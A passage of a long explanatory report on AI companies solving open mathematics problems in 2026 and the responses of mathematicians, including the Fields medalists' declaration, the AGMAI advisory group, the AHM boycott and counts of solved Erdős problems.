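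OpenAI's best argument is that mathematicians need to know what its models can do. A student choosing a thesis topic in September 2026 would want to know that an unreleased model could already solve many of the available problems. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the student would have planned several years of work without knowing this. Tao himself complains that companies disclose too little about what their models can and cannot do.

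OpenAI also argues that its results and tools speed up discovery. It lists five papers that build on its unit-distance proof. For one of them, outside researchers Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye used OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 Pro to develop a conditional result about a geometric computation, then checked and refined it themselves.

OpenAI did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize and said its goal was to report on its models' progress. Turning down $1 million is weak evidence of motive when the search cost several times as much. OpenAI does not list publicity among its reasons, but a company that sells models benefits from showing what the next one can do. The reasons it does list may still be true, but this benefit would have given OpenAI grounds to publish without them.

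### Free access for researchers

On July 29, three days before the ten August results, OpenAI announced a program to give 100,000 researchers free use of its best public models through 2027. It began with 10,000 places, including some at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris. Applicants must be active researchers at a recognized, degree-granting university with a high level of research activity. Each can invite four colleagues, who count toward the total, so the program could fill with as few as 20,000 successful applications. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on participants' data.

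Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) compares each place to a year of the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscription. At the retail price, that is $2,400 per person, or $240 million for all 100,000. OpenAI's cost is presumably lower.

The program addresses the complaint that only rich institutions can afford good models. It does less to close the gap between mathematicians and OpenAI itself, because participants get commercially available models, such as GPT‑5.6 Sol Pro in July, rather than the internal models that produced the headline results.

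In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote, "Our strategy is not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention", and added that it would not try to solve them all itself. By October it had tried about 4,000 problems. This did not contradict the literal wording, since it had not tried them all, but a mathematician who read the statement in July as a promise to let researchers choose the problems had reason to feel misled.

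### Who answers for an AI proof

With the August results, OpenAI said that naming a human author for an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent both the system's part and the nature of human intellectual work. Its staff prepared the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness, but credit the arguments to the model. The company also expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden declaration on AI and mathematics, who are worried about the technology's impact.

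This is an honest way to describe such a proof, and better than putting a mathematician's name on work that no person did. But an author normally has to credit earlier work and explain the argument to colleagues, as well as get the proof right, and a Lean certificate helps only with correctness. The experts who complained to Scientific American in August were objecting to OpenAI's scholarship.

The policy is also in tension with OpenAI's offer in September to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes proof. The offer complied with the policy because the paper would have credited the model, but it would have listed first someone who had not found the argument.

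### Anthropic's reasons and its employees' projects

Anthropic's fullest statement of its reasons accompanied the August result on the zeta function and is more modest than OpenAI's. Anthropic presents the work as the by-product of an "unreasonable challenge" from a staff member. It offers the result as the latest example of how fast AI is improving at mathematics, and as evidence that models can "extend the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas". The proof fits the second point well, since it combines two lines of published research that nobody had put together.

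Co-founder Tom Brown has given a more ambitious reason. According to Axios, he thinks much of science is a combination of engineering and mathematics, and so expects that within 12 months models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields. On this view, mathematics is practice for the rest of science. That is a reason to train models on mathematics, but not to solve one open problem rather than another.

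Anthropic itself published the zeta result. The company is less closely connected to the Jacobian counterexample, which Alpöge posted on X, and to his work on fluids with Buckmaster.

Company work and personal work were hardest to separate in November, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that he finished late on a Sunday and messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about "my ability to announce". Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Alpöge posted a four-page explanation on his own website on Friday, November 20, the day after the shares began trading. Anthropic did not answer the Associated Press's request for comment.

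An employee who asks the chief executive about announcing a result is not acting purely as a private person, regardless of which website he uses. But investors had already bought Anthropic's shares, which makes it less likely that the company used the proof to sell them. Critics can ask OpenAI to justify its choice of problems, but they have nobody to ask about most of Alpöge's choices, because Anthropic has never publicly claimed them as its own.

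### How the companies answered their critics

When several Fields medalists issued a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, OpenAI responded by asking for advice. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by September 22. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that OpenAI's response led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had proposed an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, the mathematicians OpenAI approached preferred an independent group, and the company agreed. AGMAI's nine members are unpaid and can only advise.

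On September 29, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest is advice for companies that continue anyway. A week later, OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's accompanying post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, credits AGMAI's advice and defends continued testing of internal models as a way to develop better tools for scientists, but does not mention that AGMAI had asked companies to stop. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central position.

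OpenAI did change how it releases results, though not always toward more openness:

| Release | Record of how the model worked | Failed attempts | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 1: ten results | The model's narration of its thinking for all ten | No count | All ten |
| Anthropic, August: zeta function | Detailed transcripts | 650 ideas that did not work | Yes |
| OpenAI, September 8: Navier–Stokes | An outline of how staff ran the agents | All open Millennium problems tried, one solution announced | Yes |
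| OpenAI, October 6: 372 groups of papers | Prompts and reasoning summaries for ten | About 4,000 problems tried | 42% of the results |

The October figures come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried. Counting every partial result raises the rate to 9.3%. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and the difference shows how much the rate can depend on which problems are included.

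OpenAI improved on August by publishing the number of attempts, which nobody outside the company had known then. This addresses only part of Tao's complaint, because mathematicians cannot learn from a total where the model got stuck. AGMAI had also asked for the prompts and a summary of the reasoning behind every result, but OpenAI supplied these for only ten.

OpenAI partly met some of the group's other requests. The group wanted results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. OpenAI put them on its own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with rules for revisions and citations, and wrote that it was still considering community-run alternatives. It promised better citations and explanations in future releases, although the group had asked companies to do that work before publishing. It also promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major AI results, without yet saying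 who would choose them. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to choose.

Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics, and publishing a list of corrections is the right way to take responsibility for correctness. But more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof, so mathematicians had to check those for any remaining errors.

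Anthropic is not on record as responding to the Fields medalists or AGMAI, whose recommendations apply to any company with models that could significantly affect mathematics. It had less to answer for in one respect, because it had published Claude's failures and transcripts before anyone in the group asked. On August 13, it also posted a revision of Claude's paper with a clearer proof and more historical context.

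### Which aims need a problem that someone is working on

Companies can test a model on research problems that mathematicians have already solved, which takes no open problem away from anyone. In February OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described a trial of an internal model on ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not published. At least two of the questions had been open for years before they were solved. As The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) explains, the 11 mathematicians behind First Proof designed it so that no model could have seen the problems. OpenAI judged at least five of the model's attempts likely to be correct.

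First Proof's questions can be no harder than those its authors have solved, and the authors have to write new ones for each round. A company that wants to know whether its model can do what no mathematician has done must use open problems, but it can still choose them with mathematicians and leave some out. Suppose mathematicians had asked OpenAI to drop 100 of its 4,000 problems because people were close to solving them. The model's success rate would have risen from 9.3% to 9.5% if it would have solved none of the 100, and fallen to 7% if it would have solved them all. Even in the second case, OpenAI would have learned nearly as much about its model.

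A rumor that someone has just solved a problem is also a poor reason to choose that problem as a test, because it strongly suggests that the problem is within reach. A list of problems fixed in advance measures progress more fairly, because the failures count too.

Informing the public requires publishing more than a bare announcement, as the reaction to OpenAI's news of September 21 showed. OpenAI had told mathematicians that more than 100 problems were solved but gave no details, so they could not tell whether their own problems were among them. AGMAI surveyed mathematicians about this, received over 600 replies, and recommended that companies release significant results as soon as possible. Once a model has solved a problem, keeping the solution secret wastes the time of everyone still working on it, so the company has to show restraint earlier, when it decides what to search for.

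OpenAI could object that somebody is working on every good problem, so a rule against competing with people would leave nothing worth testing. That is a fair objection to a general ban, and a company trying thousands of problems cannot know about every unfinished project. But in September OpenAI knew that somebody was ahead of it, even if it was wrong about which problem they had solved. It could have finished its test in private and waited for Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI was willing to let them go first, so it evidently did not think a short delay would defeat its purpose.

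Speeding up discovery depends even less on taking over somebody's project. Free access helps researchers with the questions they have already chosen, and OpenAI has said it is working to release the model behind the October results. But a contested problem offers a company the attention that comes from finishing first, which a quieter problem cannot.

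## Other mathematicians: restrain the companies or change the profession

Mathematicians reacted to the events of September in two ways. Some want the companies to stop solving open problems, or at least to follow the rules that mathematicians follow. Others expect the companies to continue anyway, and want mathematicians to change how they hire, publish and teach. Tao signed the best-known statement of the first view, but also hosted guest posts on his blog by several people who argued for the second.

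### The Fields medalists' declaration

On September 11, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a joint declaration. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026. Tao (2026) explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the text grew out of a week of discussions, and that the signatories skipped a wider consultation because they thought the matter urgent. In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means that a system pursues something other than what people wanted. The medalists apply the word to the companies, whose goals they consider badly at odds with those of mathematicians.

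The medalists argue that a solved problem is only a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution led to years of talks, discussions and simplifications, and ideally to a textbook account that a graduate student could follow. The companies use the same problems as a benchmark, so they have little reason to do this further work once they have the answer. The medalists fear that producing "true/false" statements in bulk "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

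Percolation, the specialty of the signatory Hugo Duminil-Copin, shows how little a bare answer can be worth. In an endless three-dimensional grid of pipes, each pipe is open with probability p and otherwise blocked. If p is small, water entering at one junction reaches only a finite part of the grid. Above a critical value, p_c, the water has a positive chance, θ(p), of spreading without limit. Mathematicians conjectured that θ(p_c) = 0, meaning that the water has no chance of spreading without limit at exactly the critical value. Hardly any of them doubted this, so a bare "true" would have taught them very little. They wanted a proof because the methods that work in two dimensions, and in very high ones, fail in three.

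Duminil-Copin (2026) raises this conjecture in *Care for a little more AI?* after conceding a good deal to the companies. He writes that the best models are already far better than he is at many mathematical tasks, and that problems with urgent applications will obviously benefit. But he doubts that the rest of mathematics needs a rapid spread of AI-generated proofs. His essay appeared on August 30, so it is probably the one Tao credited with the idea of strip-mining.

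The declaration is most convincing about students. The medalists write that they often choose a student's problem mainly to develop the student's skills. Established mathematicians can usually find another problem if a model solves theirs first, but a student loses a carefully chosen exercise. A model is also likely to solve a student's problem easily if an adviser thinks a beginner can solve it in a few years.

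Tao and the medalists both value problems for what people learn from them, and the medalists' declaration even uses his image of lighthouses. But the declaration leaves out the more distinctive parts of his warning, which concern rumors, mathematicians keeping their ideas secret, and good problems running short. Its argument would hold even if the supply of good problems were endless. It makes no specific demand. The medalists write that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology, and that mathematics will have to adapt as well.

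Mathematicians, however, were using this proxy before the companies were. Departments hire people largely for the theorems they prove, and mathematicians win Fields Medals for much the same thing. The medalists can fairly reply that this worked while people did all the solving. But anyone can now pay for a model that proves publishable theorems, so departments will need another way to judge people even if OpenAI and Anthropic never work on an open problem again.

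### What the Advisory Group asked for

AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the group's nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers, Hairer and Witten hold the Fields Medal, and Hairer is the only member among the declaration's 25 original signatories. The Institute for Advanced Study hosts the group and helps it with legal and technical matters.

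Hairer expected some criticism for joining. He argued that mathematicians who refuse to advise a company that asks how to do better cannot complain about its behavior afterwards, and that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". He also admitted that the companies could ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. Commenting on his post, Jerome Buzzi wrote that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared. Buzzi thought mathematicians should focus on organizing themselves.

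AGMAI's recommendations start from the norm that mathematicians understand the arguments in their papers, have checked them and take responsibility for them. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, AGMAI wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians have always done. If nobody understands the proof, AGMAI recommends extra duties for the company. The company should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its model found them independently. It should have a model rewrite the proof in the ordinary style of a mathematical paper, and it should publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. A company that releases many results at once should also report how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

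AGMAI also wants companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem. This request comes closest to addressing Tao's worry about rumors, because a company that picked a problem after hearing about somebody's project would have to say so in writing. OpenAI has admitted doing this with Navier–Stokes, but it has not named the source of the rumor.

Peter Woit, who teaches at Columbia University, had called for something similar the day after OpenAI's announcement. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) compares an AI search to an experiment and wants the people who run such searches to describe their setup, as experimental scientists do. A commenter objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible. Woit replied that he was less interested in reproducing results than in letting mathematicians see how the new tools work. This is a good reply, because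 a mathematician with enough money could copy a way of organizing thousands of agents but not another person's flash of insight.

AGMAI wants the companies to pay for the work of understanding their results after publication, but not to direct it. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) emphasizes the group's call for fair access to the technology, which the group hopes will keep world science from dividing into tiers. Capucci (2026) liked the order of the requests, in which the group first invites the companies not to do this at all and later remarks that they would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician access to their best models.

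### The Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) wants mathematicians to stop cooperating with the companies. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that its founders had started work before the Navier–Stokes news. They announced the association on September 12. AHM states in *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) that its main goal is to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies".

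Members publicly commit not to give commercial AI companies technical work, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI. They can also commit to not using AI models in research at all. By early October, AHM's *Members* listed 808 people, of whom 532, about two thirds, had made this optional commitment. Far more people, nearly 8,000, endorsed the medalists' declaration, but unlike AHM's members they did not have to promise to give anything up.

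On its website, AHM argues that mathematical progress depends on expertise that people acquire by writing and thinking carefully, so automating both the writing and the reading of mathematics destroys that expertise. It also argues that the industry picked mathematics to advertise its products. If so, mathematicians can withhold the expert praise that makes such advertising more valuable. Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI earlier in 2026. Howlett reports that in September Tao wrote with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement".

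Some mathematicians doubt that refusing to cooperate would have much effect. A commenter on Woit's blog wrote that even if every academic boycotted AI, the companies' income would fall only modestly. Another replied that the companies sell a tool to businesses, which may hesitate to buy from a company that competes with its customers' projects. AHM's members could also decline to read and develop the companies' proofs. The declaration implies that AI-generated ideas would then never fully become part of mathematics. But the mathematicians who cared most about those problems would lose as much as the companies.

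The three groups make quite different demands:

| Question | Fields medalists | AGMAI | AHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| May companies try open problems on internal models? | Call the use of problems as a benchmark harmful, with no specific demand | Asks them to stop | Considers it a breach of scientific norms |
| What should happen to results they already have? | Object to rushed write-ups and missing citations | Release as soon as possible, under conditions | Rejected the October release and set no conditions for a better one |
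| Should mathematicians work with the companies? | No rule | Gives free advice to any company with a large impact on mathematics | Members promise not to |
| Should mathematicians use AI? | See a potential to enhance real study | Wants fair access to powerful models | No AI-written texts; AI-free research is optional |

AHM's first commitment rules out advising AI companies, paid or unpaid, so an AGMAI member would have to give up the advisory work to join. Yet AHM appealed to AGMAI's authority in its October 7 statement on OpenAI's release of about 700 manuscripts. It called AGMAI's opening request, that companies stop such tests, "the central premise" of its position.

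AHM is right about the opening of AGMAI's text, but the phrase "central premise" does not fit the rest. AGMAI wrote that it designed its recommendations for a situation in which companies were already running such tests. The first of its three principles is that companies should release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI already had more than 100 results eight days before AGMAI published its advice, and withholding them would have gone against that principle. OpenAI does seem to have ignored the request to stop, since the October release covered 372 groups of papers, although this figure may not count the same thing as the earlier 100.

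AGMAI also differed from AHM in not rejecting the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes the advisers as calling it "the beginning, not the completion", presumably of the work needed to understand the results. AGMAI objects to models that other scientists cannot use, so OpenAI could largely address its complaint by releasing the model. That would not satisfy AHM, which regards AI tools themselves as a threat.

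Tao's views are closer to AGMAI's than to AHM's. He uses AI in his own work, and in September he suggested opening some classes of problems to automated solvers in exchange for protecting others. He still reposted AHM's statement on his blog, with a note that AI had converted the file.

### Calegari: what happens after a famous problem falls

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, also criticizes the companies' conduct. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls the October papers "atrociously written", short on proper credit and in some cases wrong. But he also finds "some tremendous ideas" in them, which contradicts AHM's claim that the release did not advance the subject. He concludes that mathematicians should focus on what they control, such as whom they hire, what they publish and how they train students, since they have very little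 say over companies worth trillions of dollars.

Calegari does not expect number theory to run out of things to do. He describes a field's central problems as the natural boundaries of what people understand at the time, so solving one opens new areas to study. His example is the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. The October release barely addressed its general problems. He writes that even if AI solved all of them, number theory would be no more finished than chemistry was after the periodic table.

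He has a favorite case of a question outliving its answer. The number ζ(3) is the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …, or about 1.202. Leonhard Euler had shown that the same sum with squares equals π²/6, but he found no such formula for cubes. In 1978 Roger Apéry proved that ζ(3) is irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of whole numbers. He did so by constructing whole numbers aₙ and bₙ for which

```
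0 < |bₙ·ζ(3) − aₙ|   and   |bₙ·ζ(3) − aₙ| → 0
```

If ζ(3) were a fraction p/q, the quantity between the bars would be a whole number divided by q, so it would be either zero or at least 1/q. But it keeps shrinking toward zero without reaching it, which is a contradiction.

Mathematicians already knew that reasoning, but they were surprised that suitable numbers existed for ζ(3). The definition of "irrational" doesn't show where those numbers come from. Calegari writes that the proof has inspired him for more than 30 years because it suggests a deeper structure that nobody has fully uncovered. He hopes AI will keep mathematicians from getting stuck at the first natural conjecture they cannot prove, so that they can study such structures.

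The example only partly supports him. Apéry's proof is short enough for a specialist to read in an afternoon, and readers could see at once which part of it was mysterious. The same may not be true of a proof that is hundreds of pages long and written by a model in a style that is unpleasant to read.

Calegari's historical precedent, the classification of finite simple groups, is more awkward for him, as he partly admits. He offers it in answer to Duminil-Copin, who wrote after the October release that OpenAI claimed to have proved every major open problem he had publicly mentioned in his career. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Daniel Gorenstein announced a program for classifying them in 1972 and declared the job done in 1983, but one case was still incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith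 needed another two decades to finish it. Calegari calls the classification a huge success and also a failure, because most mathematicians lost interest in the subject once its famous problem was gone. Rich questions remained, such as why there is a Monster, an enormous group that belongs to none of the regular families.

This precedent supports Tao at least as much as Calegari. It shows that good questions can survive a solution while the people who might have worked on them leave. In this case they left even though people had built the proof step by step and many experts understood large parts of it. Calegari wants departments to reward those who stay by offering jobs to people who rework the new proofs, as Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon did for finite groups, and who look for the paths that a quick solution bypassed. Departments could have done this on a larger scale after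 1983, and by his own account most mathematicians lost interest anyway.

Others had already begun working on practical changes. Ten days before Calegari's post, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry began a two-day meeting at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changes in hiring and evaluation that departments can begin immediately, and warns that these may temporarily mean more work for faculty. It also recommends lasting partnerships with industry, as long as mathematicians guide them. AHM's members have promised to stay out of such partnerships. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose judging candidates more by talks, discussions and oral examinations and less by papers alone, since a model can now produce a decent result within an hour.

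### Avigad: mathematics has changed before

Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, begins *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) with the philosopher Howard Stein's remark that the changes of the nineteenth century amounted to a "second birth" of mathematics. Avigad argues that a culture of reasoning rigorously and communicating that reasoning has survived every upheaval in the subject. The daily routine of picking a problem, finding it too hard, solving an easier version and then varying the parameters is recent by comparison. AI has disrupted this routine because it can easily generate the kind of result that would have made a respectable paper a year earlier.

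Avigad accepts Tao's central argument. He writes that when AI does the work, solving problems "becomes decoupled" from improving our understanding. But he thinks mathematicians can still pursue understanding, and he suggests, among other things, that they set more ambitious goals.

One way to do that is to solve harder problems. He credits Matthew Ballard with observing that AI has so far solved open problems by combining existing techniques, with great persistence and knowledge of the whole literature. This fits the best-known cases. The unit-distance proof used known results about number fields, the zeta-function bound combined two existing lines of research, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed a strategy from Madrid. Avigad doubts that every interesting question can be answered by such methods.

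He may be right, but nobody knows how hard a problem has to be to stay out of AI's reach. His post appeared on October 5, and less than seven weeks later Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. A student who takes the advice to choose something harder still doesn't know which problems are hard enough, which is what Tao complained of when he wrote that AI has no clear frontier.

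Another of Avigad's suggestions, to think bigger thoughts, is more convincing. In 1853 Bernhard Riemann offered his adviser, Carl Friedrich Gauss, three topics for a lecture he had to give to teach at Göttingen. Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann had prepared least. In the lecture, Riemann introduced the general idea of a manifold, a space that can have any number of dimensions and can curve. Albert Einstein needed this idea decades later for general relativity. Riemann was not trying to solve a recognized open problem. Avigad argues that no reinforcement-learning setup could have rewarded his choices, because the benefits were so spread out and took so long to arrive. Tao had made much the same argument about Kepler's law in the spring.

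Avigad and Tao draw different conclusions from it. Avigad is encouraged, because mathematicians choose their own problems and decide which solutions they like. Tao worries that once someone has chosen a good problem, a company can take it over. A new concept is perhaps safer than a new problem, since nobody can announce that they have finished a concept. But very few mathematicians can create concepts as Riemann did, and departments also have to find worthwhile work for second-year doctoral students. Much of that work used to be the modest kind that Avigad says AI has disrupted.

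### Sahai: more mathematicians, not fewer

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, gives a reason for the public to pay for that training. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) recalls fellow undergraduates who gave up on research because the best students understood new ideas so much faster than they did. He expects AI to put every mathematician in the same position as those who gave up. He is more impressed by AI than Avigad is, and writes that the systems he has used already produce "beautiful new ideas".

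Sahai asks readers to imagine that an AI system designs a one-terawatt fusion plant, with about the output of 1,000 large nuclear reactors. The plant relies on principles no human has thought of, and robots are ready to build it. Nothing like it has ever existed, so past experience can't show whether it is safe. The system might supply a proof that the plant is safe, but a theorem applies only to a mathematical model of the plant. Somebody has to ask whether the real materials behave as the model assumes, and what happens to the stored energy when the plant shuts down. Sahai wants society to have a "deployable intellectual reserve", his term for many groups of mathematically trained people it can call on for such questions.

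Sahai considers two objections. The first is that AI should also answer the safety questions and decide whether to build. He calls this a serious position but rejects it, because decisions of enormous consequence would then rest on reasons that no human community understands. The second is that AI will make each mathematician so productive that fewer are needed. He replies that people still need time to understand something deeply, and that no amount of computing power changes their biology.

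The fusion plant example is a good argument for having people who can understand difficult AI results, but a weaker one for pure mathematics, because nobody will be harmed if the unit-distance proof goes unread. Sahai also needs to train his reserve, and mathematicians usually train young people by giving them open problems they can just about solve. If Tao is right that such problems are disappearing, Sahai's plan is at risk too, unless working through AI-generated ideas can train people equally well. Sahai thinks it can, and he pictures research groups that each spend a term or a year on one set of ideas, with AI helping them.

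Sahai expects more good ideas than people can absorb, so he sees human attention as the scarce resource. This differs from the shortage Tao described in September, but Tao had said much the same as Sahai at the mathematicians' congress in July, and he commented on a draft of Sahai's post. Sahai thanked GPT‑6 Astra for helping him write the post, and that help would have disqualified it under AHM's rules if it had been a mathematical text.

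### Why chess is a poor comparison

In his account of the Navier–Stokes affair, Tristan Buckmaster called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People still play chess, so perhaps mathematicians can carry on in the same spirit. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) partly agree, since winning is the aim of a game but seldom the only reason people play it. But they think that accepting the comparison concedes too much, because mathematics is not a game that a machine can win.

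De Toffoli and Duede think OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes question without solving the problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which conveys ideas that people can grasp, explain to others and use elsewhere. OpenAI's Lean proof is a logical proof. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, but AI can produce ones that are not, and De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution needs to be both.

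They do not treat intelligibility as enough on its own. William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces contained a major insight, but his proofs were incomplete. In 1993, two mathematicians complained that work of this sort could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Lean removes the roadblock of an incomplete proof, but not the one that arises when everyone knows a theorem is true and nobody can build on it.

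Under their definition, an answer without an intelligible proof is not a solution, so OpenAI did not use up the Navier–Stokes problem in September, because the part mathematicians cared about was still undone. Tao's proposed "analysis-required" label would apply the same idea. But if hiring committees and newspapers regard the problem as solved, mathematicians may not want to do the remaining work, even if they agree that it is the more valuable half.

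The comparison with chess also fails for a reason that favors Tao. Every game of chess starts from a full board, so a computer that wins takes nothing away from the next two players, but once AI has solved an open problem, no mathematician can be the first to solve it. De Toffoli and Duede would answer that mathematics is much more than solving problems, since mathematicians also develop concepts, connect distant fields, ask new questions and teach. This part of their argument would hold even if AI learned to write very clear proofs.

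András Juhász of Oxford welcomes the machines' solutions more than any of the others. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. He admits that he too fears for his job. His position is the clearest rejection of Tao's suggestion that some problems may have to be off-limits to automated solvers. His argument depends on people being able to keep their ability without the problems on which they have always developed it.

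### Supply, understanding and openness

Both camps want mathematics to produce understanding, so much of their disagreement comes down to matters of fact.

One disagreement is about the supply of good problems. Calegari expects solved problems to lead to new ones, while Tao expects good problems to disappear faster than people can find replacements. The fields that AI has affected most should show who is right, depending on whether people there still have problems they consider worth years of work.

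Another question is how much mathematicians learn from machine proofs, how long it takes them, and whether anyone wants to do the work. The medalists, De Toffoli and Duede doubt that a machine's solution brings much understanding. Calegari already sees ideas worth having in the October papers, and Sahai thinks that enough people, given time, can absorb such ideas.

The last is openness, which most of these writers barely discuss, although Tao ended his thread with it. A commenter on Woit's blog thought mathematicians might have to become as secretive as Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for years and told almost nobody. If many do, neither camp's remedy will work well, because companies won't know which projects to stay away from, and departments can't reward mathematicians for explaining and sharing ideas they are afraid to mention.

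## Whether good problems are running out

Calegari and Tao disagree about how fast people and machines solve good problems and how fast mathematicians find new ones. Several groups count solved problems, but no one tracks new ones. The results of autumn 2026 give some idea of where new problems come from and how long they stay unsolved.

### The Erdős problems by date

Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems has the longest record. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on it moved from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or five to six a month. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reported in February that AI tools had helped move about 100 more to solved since October, or roughly 25 a month.

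| Date | Solved, at least partly with AI | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to February 2026 | About 100, mostly by finding old solutions | 1,179 problems listed |
| January 2026 | 4 new solutions and 9 forgotten ones, by Google DeepMind | 700 problems marked open |
| May 2026 | 9 formal statements, by Google DeepMind | 353 statements |
| May 20 to August 1, 2026 | 4 problems, by OpenAI | 1,217 listed in August, with 652 still open |
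| August to October 29, 2026 | 17 problems, by anyone, with or without AI | 68 that Bloom picked as the hardest and most interesting |

Most of the 100 had not really been open. Google's Gemini, for example, found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had solved problem 1089 by accident. Finding a forgotten proof does not use up a good problem, because the problem was already solved. By February Howlett knew of at least two cases in which a model had produced an original proof with little human help.

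Even the new solutions are hard to count. Google DeepMind's nine solutions in May were to formal statements that, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*, cover only seven problems. The system unambiguously resolved four of those. Whether it resolved a fifth depended on what Erdős had meant by "density". The other two are still open because the system solved only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

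The list also cannot show whether new problems are replacing the old ones. Erdős died in 1996, so the list grows only when Bloom catalogs another of Erdős's questions. The total rose this way from 1,179 in February to 1,217 in August. Once Bloom has found them all, the number of open problems on the list can only fall, even if living mathematicians keep asking good questions.

### Bloom's 68 hardest

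Bloom used to criticize people who treated his list as a test of AI, because the problems vary so much. Many that AI solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until his website revived them. He therefore chose the problems for Epoch AI's benchmark himself, looking for the hardest and most interesting of the 652 open ones. A human solution to each, whether positive or negative, had to be "worthy of a paper in a high-level journal".

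The result is 68 statements, about a tenth of the open list. They cover only 65 problems, partly because one appears three times. That problem is to find how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance one have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate statement for each.

This is the closest thing to a census of good open problems in Tao's sense, although one mathematician conducted it and it reflects his tastes. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A single new idea about Sidon sets might settle all seven, though Bloom would be surprised if one did.

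Bloom estimated that by August AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. The first benchmark scores also suggested slow progress, since GPT‑6 Astra solved only two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to 72 hours and $300, and had to write its proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded that AI breakthroughs on such problems were "real but still fairly uncommon".

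Epoch AI then ran Astra again under looser rules and with larger budgets, which brought the total solved to five problems at a cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra worked through 56 of the other 63 problems two to five times each, and none of those 172 attempts succeeded.

*FrontierMath Erdős* reports that by October 29, eight weeks later, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That is a quarter of the list in about three months. The 12 newly solved problems all came from the 63 that Astra had failed to solve. At least five were among the 56 it had tried repeatedly, because only seven of the 63 were outside that group. A mathematician who read the September results and chose a problem that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve could still have seen it solved by the end of October. This supports Tao's complaint that AI has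 no clear frontier.

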